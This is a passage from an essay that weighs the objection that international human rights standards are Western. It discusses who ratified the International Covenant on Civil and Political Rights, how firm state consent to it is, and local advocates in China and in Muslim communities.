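### The charge that these standards are Western

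Governments often answer this criticism by saying that the critics are imposing Western standards. The objection has some merit, and the government of Vietnam or Saudi Arabia can reasonably ask why an American group should grade it. Human Rights Watch has its headquarters in New York, and Freedom House long received most of its money from the US government. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights only in 1992, with reservations, and has never ratified the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights.

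These facts are a good reason to check a group's evidence, but they do not make the legal standard American. The General Assembly adopted the covenant by 106 votes to none in 1966, when dozens of newly independent African and Asian states were already members. Russia, Iran, Vietnam and Turkey later chose to join, so they are being held to a rule they accepted.

The argument that states consented to the covenant has weaknesses. The Soviet Union ratified it for what is now Russia, and the Shah's government ratified it for Iran four years before the revolution. Consent is clearer in Vietnam, where the Communist Party that rules today joined in 1982. States also can't easily withdraw. The covenant has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the UN replied that it could do so only if every other party agreed. And the argument doesn't apply to China, Saudi Arabia or the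 UAE, which have never ratified the covenant.

For those countries, the better answer comes from people who live there or share the culture. Women Living Under Muslim Laws, speaking on behalf of women whose governments claim to defend their traditions, objected to Russia's resolutions. Human Rights in China reported that a growing number of Chinese citizens organised open letters urging their leaders to ratify the covenant. The signatories may not speak for most Chinese people, but their government has never let the country debate the question freely.
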